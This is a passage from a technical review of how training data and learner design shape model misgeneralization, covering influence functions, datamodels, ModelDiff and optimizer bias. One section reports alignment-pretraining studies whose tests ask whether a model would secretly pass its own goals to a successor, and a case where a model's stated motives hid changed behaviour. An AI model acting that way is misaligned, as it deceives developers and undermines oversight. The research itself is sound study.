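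A model that learns a construction this way must be using indirect evidence, meaning sentences that lack the construction but still carry information about it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Dai and colleagues found that their influential sentences partly met the grammatical definition of the missing construction about 4.7 times as often as random sentences. For the five constructions common enough to compare directly, removing 60,000 indirect sentences did more harm than removing 60,000 direct ones. However, many direct examples remained in the corpus, so this does not show that indirect evidence matters more overall.

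Models do not always generalise from indirect evidence. Oba and colleagues (2024) inserted invented words into the training text. A direct example had the form "W loves herself", where W is the invented word, and an indirect one had the form "W helping the child loves herself". The models learned from the direct examples but failed to generalise from the indirect ones. The indirect examples may have failed because an invented word appears only where the researchers put it, while an ordinary construction shares its parts with thousands of other sentences.

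Sindlinger and colleagues also found larger effects than the earlier filtering studies. With 1.3 billion tokens or more, filtering lowered accuracy to about chance or below for three of their four constructions. For words such as "anymore", the drop in accuracy grew from 16 points at 68 million tokens to 32 points at 5.6 billion. They deliberately chose constructions that depend on a few specific words or rare sentence types, which probably have fewer substitutes elsewhere in the corpus. The filtering studies therefore don't support a general claim that language models can do without direct examples.

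The result can also depend on the learner. Yang and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on as many words as a young child might hear, with three seeds each. After they removed the direct examples, transformers trained on 10 million words still beat chance on all four constructions tested, though on one they scored only 52.8%, where guessing gives 50%. LSTMs did not beat chance on all four, even with 50 million words.

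One of the constructions was the contraction "wanna", which is correct in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?" With 50 million words, filtering raised the transformers' accuracy on it from 75.2% to 84.9% and lowered the LSTMs' from 71.7% to 63.6%. Filtering also helped the transformers and hurt the LSTMs at 10 and 30 million words, although results varied widely across seeds. This is a strict interaction between data and learner, since the direction of the effect depended on the learner.

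### Adding text about AI behaviour

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether language models behave badly as AI assistants partly because they were trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by midtraining on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. One model received the ordinary text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to keep the total the same. Two more models received the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

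Each test question had two options. In one question, the model must design its successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model picks the harmful option, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. The researchers then gave all the models the same post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. The post-training data included example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers, some of them about safety.

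| Text about AI | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 31% |
| Good-AI documents throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good-AI documents in midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Good-AI documents in the last 1% of training | 1% | 15% |
| Bad-AI documents throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad-AI documents in midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Bad-AI documents in the last 1% of training | 74% | 46% |

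Adding good examples worked much better than removing existing text about AI. It also lowered the score from 40% to 6% on questions drawn from a textbook, for which the researchers had written no documents. The two sets of synthetic documents share a format and a topic, so the gap between 9% and 51% must come mainly from how the AI systems in the documents behave.

The evidence about negative documents is weaker. When they were spread throughout training, they raised the score by only 6 points and had no effect on the textbook questions. After post-training, that model scored lower than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. Negative documents added late had a much larger effect, part of which survived post-training. But each row of the table is a single training run, and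 the published error margins cover only variation in prompt wording, so the rise from 45% to 51% could be due to the random seed. The drop from 45% to 9% is hard to attribute to the seed.

The best time to add the documents is also uncertain. In the base models, late insertion had the largest effect, even though it used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports the opposite for a different kind of text, first-person reflections on values, which worked less well when they appeared only in midtraining than when they were added to about 10% of pretraining documents.

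OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used documents from Tice and colleagues' dataset to train a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One copy received about 340 million tokens of good-AI documents, another received the same amount of bad-AI documents, and a third received neither. All three then had the same reasoning training and no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models scored in the expected order but closer together. On a varied set of chat tests, the good-AI and bad-AI copies mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, their average scores did not differ significantly.

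In the chat results, the bad-AI documents did as well as the good examples. Without that comparison, OpenAI might have credited any improvement to the good examples' message. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment, whatever their message, may have made the topic more prominent to the model. The effect that Tice and colleagues found is therefore real on questions close to the documents, but there is little sign that it carries over to realistic tasks.

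*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test in which a model assigned ships to trade routes and could either follow a charter of rules or choose the cheapest crew. During midtraining, the model read 190 million tokens about dispatchers motivated by either the charter or profit. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. The midtraining text largely determined how the model acted on new cases where the motives led to different choices. The 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time after reading about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after reading about profit.

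Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive reduced charter-following from 90% to 13% and profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the charter model trained with the conflicting examples still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the one trained without them, so asking it about its motives would not have revealed the change.

Rules that appeared only in the midtraining text transferred less well. When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time. A control model trained on an equal amount of unrelated text followed them 19% of the time. The gain shrank when the midtraining text described these two rules without showing anyone following them.

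### What a result can establish

A changed result after retraining shows that the data mattered for this learner, but the learner's bias may have mattered too. Qin and colleagues changed only the data, but they cite a finding by Ahuja and colleagues that transformers learned hierarchical rules only when trained to predict each next word. If so, the effect of centre-embedded sentences depends partly on the training objective.

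Baines and colleagues also compared two final training stages on a smaller model. Training on text about the charter raised charter-following by 34% over the control when the final stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples, but by only 8% when it was reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The control model was trained on less text in this experiment (50 million tokens against 190 million), so the exact figures are uncertain. But this mismatch was the same for both final stages, so it can't easily explain the gap between their results.

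An unchanged result is harder to interpret because the data may contain the same information twice. Suppose that either of two groups of examples, X or Y, is enough to teach the wrong rule. Then removing only X has no effect, so B(D, L) − B(D without X, L) = 0. Removing only Y also has no effect, but removing both would fix the problem. Indirect evidence works this way. The filter may also have missed some examples. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect this for sentences such as "There are few cars", the one construction that their larger models still handled well after filtering.

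A small average change can also result from larger changes that cancel out. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported particular facts, such as which city is a country's capital, and accuracy on 601 facts fell from 18.8% to 15.1%, a net loss of about 22 facts. But the filtered model missed 52 facts that the full model got right, so it must have gained about 30 others. One reason is that removing "Warsaw" from the text also removed a wrong answer that the model might have given to questions about other capitals.

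The remaining possibility is a learner-driven cause. A network that strongly favours the wrong rule may learn it from any version of the data consistent with that rule. If researchers remove more of the suspected evidence and nothing changes, this explanation becomes more likely, but to confirm it they have to change the learner as well.

Removing training data is especially uninformative when every example fits both the intended rule and the unintended one. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, it is also there in every subset of those levels, so removing levels can't rule out "run right". Ruling it out requires new levels with the coin somewhere else.

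Searching for redundant groups by retraining soon becomes too expensive. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one of their models at about $35,000. A corpus divided into 100 groups of documents has 4,950 pairs of groups, and retraining without each pair, using a single seed, would cost about $173 million at that price.

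## Influence functions and datamodels

Influence functions and datamodels both predict how a model would behave if it were retrained on different data. Influence functions use the derivatives of one trained model, while datamodels use the results of many retrained models. Both methods score each training example for a chosen behaviour, and when that behaviour is wrong, the examples with high scores may have contributed to it. Researchers compute each score for one learner, so a high score can't by itself show that the data caused a misgeneralization. Comparing the scores of two learners can show a difference between the learners.

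### Deriving the influence formula

Let ℓ(θ, z) be the loss of a model with weights θ on a training example z, and let φ(θ) be a number that measures the behaviour of interest. φ must change smoothly with the weights, so it cannot be a wrong-cue rate, which jumps whenever an answer flips. For their grammar tests, Dai and colleagues used the margin m, the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. They then took −log σ(m), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so that pairs the model already gets right by a wide margin contribute little. For the coin agent, φ could be the log-probability of moving right minus that of moving towards the coin, in levels where those directions differ.

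Sindlinger and colleagues derive the formula as follows.

1. Training finds the weights θ* with the lowest average loss over n examples. At a minimum the average slope is zero, so (1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(θ*, zᵢ) = 0. The gradient ∇ℓ is a list of slopes, one for each weight.
2. Give one example, z, an extra weight ε. The minimum moves to new weights θ_ε, where (1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(θ_ε, zᵢ) + ε∇ℓ(θ_ε, z) = 0. Setting ε = −1/n cancels the term for z and so removes the example.
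3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε at ε = 0. The result is H(dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(θ*, z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*, z). H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how fast the slope changes as the weights move.
4. Multiply by the gradient of the behaviour to find how φ responds: dφ/dε = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z).
5. Set ε = −1/n to estimate the effect of removing z:

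φ(without z) − φ(with z) ≈ (1/n) ∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z).

Removing training example z removes its gradient from the total loss gradient. Multiplying the removed gradient by H⁻¹, the inverse Hessian of the loss, estimates how the weights would shift, with larger shifts in directions where the loss curves less. The dot product of this shift with ∇φ estimates the resulting change in behaviour.

A model with one weight illustrates how accurate the formula is. Suppose the model outputs θ for every input. Eight of its ten training examples have the target 0, and two have the target 10. With the loss ½(θ − y)², training gives the mean of the targets, θ* = 2. Let φ be the output, so ∇φ = 1. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so H = 1. At θ*, an example with the target 10 has the gradient 2 − 10 = −8. The formula predicts that removing one such example changes the output by (1/10) × (−8) = −0.8,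 from 2 to 1.2. Retraining on the other nine examples gives 10/9, or about 1.11.

If both examples with the target 10 are removed, adding their scores predicts a change of −1.6, to 0.4, while retraining gives 0. The estimated change is too small because the formula still divides by ten when only eight examples remain. In this model, the true effect of removing k of n examples is n/(n − k) times the estimate, so removing 1% of the data leads to an error of about 1%.

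### Approximating the curvature

A language model the size of GPT-2 has about 10⁸ weights, so its Hessian has about 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store or invert. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three workarounds, all of which compress the gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix. This approximately preserves how well any two gradients align.

Gradient similarity, the method that needs the least compute, ignores curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix. The score then depends only on how closely the training example's gradient points in the same direction as the query's gradient, where the query is the test input on which researchers want to explain the model's behaviour. Its weakness is that a direction common to most gradients can dominate the scores.

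TrackStar replaces H with an average of ĝĝᵀ over training examples and queries, where ĝ is a compressed gradient. Inverting this matrix shrinks the directions that many gradients share, so the scores depend more on the less common directions that an example and a query share. TrackStar takes one extra pass through the training data.

K-FAC approximates the curvature itself, one layer at a time. The gradient of a layer's weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the layer's input a and the slope s of the loss at its output. If a and s are statistically independent, the layer's curvature is the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of ssᵀ. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a curvature matrix with 10¹² entries, but A and S have only a million each. Inverting the full matrix then only requires inverting A and S, because (A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗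 S⁻¹. Since a and s are not actually independent, EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one in another pass through the data. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from this correction and used K-FAC for their main results.

They also scaled every gradient to the same length so that a few examples with huge gradients would not top every list. This seems to have raised the scores of very short texts. When they traced facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

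### What the scores measure in a neural network

The derivation requires a true minimum at which the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by Grosse, Bae and colleagues, gives two reasons why neural networks don't meet this condition. First, their Hessian can be singular, meaning the loss is flat in some direction and H⁻¹ does not exist. Second, developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting. The usual remedy for a singular Hessian is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. This makes the matrix invertible but also changes the quantity that the formula estimates.

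Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between influence scores and actual retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from the original starting weights, while the formula describes small movements around the final ones. A network can have many equally good minima, so the two may end in different places.
- Damping penalizes movement away from the final weights.
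- If training stopped early, further training changes the model even when nobody removes an example.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- The software only approximates H⁻¹.

The first three parts accounted for most of the difference in every neural network they tested. These parts are not calculation errors. They arise because the scores approximate something other than retraining, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it directly, they start from the trained weights θˢ and minimize

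(1/n) Σ Dᵢ − ε ℓ(θ, z) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where Dᵢ measures how far the model's prediction on training example i has moved from its original prediction. The result is a model that does slightly worse on z but otherwise keeps its predictions and weights close to the original ones.

The table gives their correlations between influence scores and three measured effects of removing one example, for networks trained on images of handwritten digits.

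| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Retraining from the final weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each correlation comes from only 20 removed examples, so most of the values in the first two columns could be chance, but those in the last column are clearly different. Bae and colleagues reject earlier work's description of influence functions as "fragile" and conclude that they accurately estimate a different quantity.

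For some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, the PBRF is just as useful as retraining. It is less suitable for diagnosing misgeneralization, because calling a cause data-driven is a claim about what the learner would have learned from other data. The coin agent may have learned to run right early in training because of the levels it saw first. Adjusting the finished agent to do worse on one of those levels, while preserving its other behaviour, would probably not make it go for the coin.

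#### Seed noise

Retraining is itself a noisy standard, because the seed changes the result. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, divide the error of any prediction f̂ of a model's output f into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²],

where E is the average over seeds. A better method can reduce the first part. The second part is the variation between seeds, which no method can attribute to the data.

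One response is to predict how changing the data shifts the whole distribution of models across seeds, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) call distributional attribution. It suits the questions in this field because the average B(D, L) and the spread around it are both properties of that distribution.

Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the initial parameters and the data order, and ask how different data would have changed this particular model. Their method, MAGIC, differentiates through the entire training run. Each training step computes the model's next state from its current state and the weighted examples, so applying the chain rule from the last step to the first gives the exact effect of a tiny change in each example's weight. The calculation doesn't require training to reach a minimum, and it doesn't use an inverse Hessian. When they removed random 1% subsets of an image classifier's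 training data, the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

This is strong evidence that earlier methods failed because they approximated the derivative badly. It does not show that the derivative can predict a switch from one rule to another, which is a much larger change than losing a random 1% of the data causes. MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which doubling a small change to an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, so researchers have to modify them first, which changes the learner. The small transformers that swung between two grammar rules would probably be hard cases. Compute is also a limit, because one derivative takes about as much as the training run,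 according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). That derivative covers every possible subset of the data, but each new query needs another one.

Kreer and colleagues (2026) use Bayesian influence functions, another way to avoid the inverse Hessian. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as sampling many sets of weights close to a checkpoint, favouring those with low training loss, and recording each sample's loss on the training example and on the query. The score is the covariance of the two losses, up to a sign, so an example scores highly if its loss tends to rise and fall with the query's. This works at any checkpoint, even before training has converged, but it still describes only the neighbourhood of that checkpoint.

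#### Groups of examples

To predict the effect of removing a group, researchers usually add the scores of its members. This fails when examples can replace one another. In the earlier case where either X or Y is enough to teach the wrong rule, accurate leave-one-out scores are zero for both, so adding them wrongly predicts that removing both would have no effect. The straight-line approximation also becomes less accurate for larger groups. Bae and colleagues found that its error rose sharply as they removed more of the training data.

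### Testing the scores by retraining

The best way to test influence scores is to check them against examples already known to matter. Sindlinger and colleagues had such examples from their ablations, in which models trained without certain sentences failed to learn the corresponding grammar. They then scored a sample of five million training sentences and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring ones contained the property in question. They ranked sentences by their influence on the correct test sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, to isolate the property from everything the two test sentences share.

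In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the share was at most 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", 51% for words such as "anymore", 30% for reflexives such as "himself", and 35% for facts. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. BM25, a standard word-matching search, found reflexives perfectly, so more sophisticated methods are not always better.

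Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. A researcher who expects the top ten to show the cause directly could therefore be misled. The contrast also requires a matched pair of test sentences, since ranking sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough for "anymore" and for reflexives.

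Dai and colleagues trained 270 new models for the removals described in the previous section. Removing high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 44.4 points more than removing random sentences, depending on the construction. It also lowered accuracy more than removing sentences picked by word-matching, so the scores reflected more than shared vocabulary. Direct examples of a construction made up a median of only 5.7% of its 60,000 highest-scoring sentences.

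The learned rule was also fragile. The models scored 82% on sentences with "only", but removing the sentences with high influence scores lowered that score by 42 points more than removing random ones did. A good test score can therefore depend on a small part of the data. However, Dai and colleagues warn that their result does not show that influence scores predict the size of the effect of retraining. The test supports using influence scores to choose large groups of examples to remove, which is a more limited claim than one about any single example.

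Results for fine-tuning are less consistent. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on 64,000 examples and studied whether the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They took the 1,600 examples with the highest or lowest scores and either deleted them or doubled their weight. The effects were weak, often no better than for random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction. In a similar test of safety refusals, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 scored 79.2% on one set of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning. The score fell to 78.4% when they deleted the examples that supposedly helped, and also when they deleted those that supposedly harmed.

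Luo and colleagues then kept the selected instructions but replaced the responses with statements that the question could not be answered. After this change, OLMo2-7B declined 60% to 63% of unanswerable questions, compared with 47% after ordinary fine-tuning and 50% when they rewrote random examples. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though removing those examples did little.

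Dai and colleagues also removed about 2.5% of the data, but they trained small models from scratch over many passes, whereas Luo and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models for one pass. The behaviour Luo and colleagues studied may have come largely from pretraining, or other fine-tuning examples may have replaced the deleted ones. Either would explain why deletion had little effect, but the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

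The formula can also score examples that are not in the training set. For a new example, ε is +1/n, and the sign of the estimate changes. A developer could therefore estimate the effect of a distinguishing example, such as a level with the coin on the left, before adding it. When Luo and colleagues scored their rewritten examples this way, the scores of those that had supposedly harmed the behaviour changed sign, in line with the effect of retraining.

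#### Scoring a concept instead of a loss

The choice of φ can matter as much as the approximation of H. If φ is the loss on one response, the scores reflect everything in that response, including its wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead represents a trait as a direction v in the space of activations, the values a network computes inside one of its layers. It sets φ to the dot product ⟨v, a(x)⟩, where a(x) is the vector of activations for a test input x, and keeps the rest of the influence formula the same.

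In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training data by topic. With ordinary influence functions, the topics included legal terms and tax relief. When they scored a direction for "evil" instead, the topics were criminality and conspiracy theories, and most of the influence came from the harmful half of the training data.

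They tested the rankings by removing examples from four datasets that cause emergent misalignment and fine-tuning again. Removing the examples with the highest concept scores reduced the "evil" trait more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. Fine-tuning on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce more of the trait than fine-tuning on the full dataset.

Simpler methods sometimes worked as well. Taking the dot product of v with a training example's own activations was about 20 times faster than computing influence. Fine-tuning on the safest 5% of a real set of assistant conversations, selected with this method, gave the same instruction-following score as the full dataset (67) and a lower "evil" score (0.8 against 2.3, on a scale of 100). But the method failed on some datasets that differed greatly from the test questions, such as one with mathematical mistakes.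 It also measures only whether an example resembles the trait in the model before fine-tuning, and does not estimate the effect of training on that example.

### Datamodels and TRAK

A datamodel takes its evidence from real retraining. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, describe the method, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. Researchers draw many random subsets S₁, S₂, … of the training set, train a model on each, and record the output f(x, S_k) on a test input x. They then fit a weight wᵢ for each training example, so that adding the weights of the examples in a subset predicts the output. The fit minimizes

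Σ_k (f(x, S_k) − w·1_k)² + λ‖w‖₁,

where 1_k is a list with a 1 for each example in S_k and a 0 for each of the others. The last term pushes most weights to zero, since a prediction usually depends on only a few examples.

Datamodels can detect substitutes that leave-one-out scores miss. Suppose again that either X or Y is enough to teach the wrong rule, and that each group is in half of the subsets, independently of the other. The wrong-cue rate is 100% if at least one group is present and 0% if neither is. The average rate is 100% among subsets with X and 50% among those without X, because half of those still contain Y. A datamodel with a constant term therefore gives X a weight of 50 points and, by the same reasoning, gives Y 50 as well. These weights identify both groups and correctly predict a drop of 100 points if both are removed. However, they wrongly predict a drop of 50 if only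 one is removed, because a linear function can't represent the substitution.

The drawback is cost, since an accurate datamodel may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs. TRAK approximates the same scores with far fewer, in five steps:

1. Replace the network with a linear approximation around its final weights. Each example is then represented by the gradient of the model's output on it.
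2. Compress these gradients with a random matrix.
3. Treat the result as logistic regression, a simple model for which a good formula for leave-one-out effects already exists. With φ(x) as the compressed gradient for the test input and Φ as the matrix of those for the training examples, the scores are φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀQ. Q gives more weight to training examples on which the model is less sure of the correct answer.
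4. Average over several models trained on random subsets, because the data can't explain differences between seeds.
5. Set small scores to zero.

To evaluate a method, Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data and averaged the five models' outputs for each half. They then measured the rank correlation between these averages and the outputs predicted from the method's scores. TRAK did about as well as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. The random halves all have nearly the same mix of examples, however. Removing every example of one kind changes the mix much more, and a method could do well on random halves and still predict the effect of that removal badly. TRAK is also not always the better choice for deciding which data to change. When Luo and colleagues used different methods to choose which training responses to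 rewrite for a small OLMo2 model, EK-FAC scores led to larger changes than TRAK scores.

### Comparing scores across learners

Even a perfect influence score would describe only one learner's entries in the table of B(D, L), because it predicts the effect of changing the data with the learner held fixed. In the invented example from earlier, an accurate method applied to learner L1 would predict the 80-point effect of changing the data, but not that switching to L2 would remove 70 points on the same data.

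Some training examples will also rank highest whatever caused the behaviour. Some coin levels will always score highest for "run right", even though every level fits "go for the coin" equally well. If another learner trained on the same levels and went for the coin, some levels would score highest for that behaviour too. A high score therefore shows which examples this learner used, or would respond to, but not why it learned one rule from them instead of another.

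Influence rankings differ between learners. Luo and colleagues ranked the same 64,000 examples for each of their four models. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo2 shared 41.5% of their 1,600 highest-scoring examples, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. But 15.2% of the lowest-scoring examples for Gemma3-4B were among the highest-scoring for the smaller OLMo2, so the same example can apparently support a behaviour in one model and oppose it in another. Still, when they used the smaller OLMo2's ranking to choose examples and rewrote them for the other three models, the effects were generally larger than for random examples, so part of what makes an example influential carries over between models. The models differ in both pretraining data and design, and by the convention used here, both count as differences in the learner when the fine-tuning data stay fixed.

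Researchers should not compare raw scores between two models. Luo and colleagues point out that the gradients and the curvature both change from one checkpoint to another, so a score of 5 in one model and a score of 3 in another are not on the same scale. Rankings and normalized scores are safer to compare. Researchers also need to train each learner with several seeds, since two models from the same learner may rank examples differently.

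#### ModelDiff

*MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) turned this comparison into a procedure for finding features that one learner uses and another does not. The procedure doesn't require guessing the difference in advance.

1. Fit datamodels for the same test inputs under both learners, using the same training set. Each input x now has two lists of weights, w₁ and w₂, with one entry per training example. Scale both lists to length 1.
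2. Remove the shared part from the first list: r = w₁ − (w₁·w₂)w₂. If w₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and w₂ = (1, 0), then r = (0, 0.6). Both learners use the first training example to classify this input, but only the first learner uses the second.
3. Look for patterns in r that recur across many test inputs, using principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation in a dataset.
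4. For each pattern, collect the test inputs that match it best, and look for a feature that they have in common.
5. Add that feature to other test inputs and measure how much the predictions of each learner change.

The last step is necessary because the fourth depends on human judgement, and people can see a pattern in almost any collection of pictures. An imagined feature should not affect one learner's predictions more than the other's.

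In one case study, Shah, Park and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture but different optimizer settings. The first learner used a learning rate of 0.1 and 256 images per step, and its models averaged 93% accuracy. The second used a learning rate of 0.02 and 1,024 images per step, and its models averaged 89%. The first learner's training was noisier because it took larger steps based on fewer images. For the second learner, the procedure found a group of trucks seen from the front, with a similar rectangular cab and cargo area. The researchers then added a small patch of two high-contrast rectangles, eight pixels in size, to other test images. The patch raised average confidence in "truck" by 7 percentage points in the second learner's models and by 2 points in the first learner's. Larger patches widened the gap.

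The training images were the same for both learners, so this difference in how strongly models rely on a cue is learner-driven. The learning rate and the number of images per step changed together, so we can't tell which was responsible. We also can't tell whether the cue caused many wrong answers, since a 7-point rise in confidence may not change the predicted class. Either learner could pick up the cue only because the training images contained trucks with rectangular shapes.

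In another case study, researchers added yellow polka dots to a picture. This raised confidence in "salamander" by 14 points in classifiers trained with augmentation (random crops and mirrored images) and by 2 points in those trained without it. Shah, Park and colleagues count augmentation as part of the learning algorithm, but under the convention used here the altered copies are data, so the difference is a data effect.

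ModelDiff can also find differences that don't show up in ordinary test results. It found similar patterns when the researchers restricted the analysis to images on which the two learners gave the same predictions. Two learners can therefore agree on every available test input and still depend on different cues. In that case, a developer would otherwise learn of a misgeneralization only after deployment.

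## Changing the learner while the data stay fixed

To measure a learner effect, B(D, L1) − B(D, L2), researchers train two learners on the same data and compare how often each follows the wrong cue. This comparison is difficult because a learner has many parts, and changing one often changes what the others do.

### Separating the architecture from the optimizer

An architecture favours some functions before any training. A network with random weights already computes some function f, and simple functions come up far more often than complicated ones. Let P(f) be the chance of drawing f in this way. If we keep only the random networks that fit a training set S, the chance that one of them computes f is

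P(f|S) = P(f)/P(S) if f fits S, and 0 if it does not,

where P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit S. This calculation involves no optimizer, so P(f|S) reflects only the architecture and the distribution of the random weights. To find out what the optimizer adds, researchers compare P(f|S) with P_opt(f|S), the chance that training from random starting weights ends at f.

As an invented example, suppose a random network has a 3 in a million chance of computing "run right" and a 1 in a million chance of computing "go for the coin", and no other function fits the levels. P(f|S) is then 75% for "run right". If 75% of trained agents run right, the optimizer has not changed the architecture's bias. If 99% do, the optimizer has strengthened that bias, and if 10% do, the optimizer has reversed it.

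Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made this comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), using small tasks such as telling odd digits from even ones. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is an optimizer that adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. The researchers treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ functions. To estimate P_opt(f|S), they trained up to a million networks on 10,000 images and counted how often each function appeared. Random networks would almost never fit that many images, so the researchers estimated P(f|S) with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly only if their layers are infinitely wide.

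For the most common functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the total probability under both. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture is the main source of inductive bias and that the optimizer and its settings make "second order" differences. But their test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the common functions differed on only a few labels, and the experiment could not show which of two equally good cues a network would use.

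Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, avoided the infinite-width approximation by drawing random networks until some fitted the data, a method called guess and check. Chiang and colleagues had earlier used this method to argue that SGD contributes little to generalization. One comparison used 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3% and guess and check did not improve.

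The earlier starting weights were too large. They produced large outputs, so the loss was close to zero once a network labelled every training image correctly. The gradients then almost vanished and SGD stopped improving the network. Random networks don't have this problem, because rescaling one of their layers doesn't change the labels they assign. The poor choice of starting weights had hidden the effect of SGD, another part of the learner.

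Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. They attributed an effect to the architecture if it appeared with both guess and check and SGD, and to SGD if it appeared only with SGD. Wider networks did better with SGD but not with guess and check, so they attributed the improvement to SGD. Deeper networks did worse with guess and check, and the same or worse with SGD, so they attributed the decline to the architecture. They could test only two-class tasks with at most 32 training images, because random guesses would label all 32 correctly only once in about 4.3 billion attempts.

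In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a model in which a product of weight matrices has to reconstruct an unknown matrix from a few measurements. They proved that as the network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than a random network that ignores the data. Gradient descent is known to do well in this setting, so this was the first proven case in which good generalization requires it. They also proved that guess and check becomes perfect as the network gets deeper, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein observed. This depth result assumes a network with no nonlinear activation function, so it may not apply to ordinary networks.

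The disagreement may come partly from the amount of data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so a network with N weights has 2ᴺ possible settings. They estimated how many of these settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Their program changed a few weights at a time and steered away from accuracy combinations it had already visited often, which let it reach the extremely rare networks that fit every training image. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 300 to 600 images.

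This is consistent with the idea that data can substitute for bias. But the added images came from the same distribution as the test images, so the optimizer's influence may not shrink when the new examples also fit the wrong rule.

### When a different optimizer changes the cue

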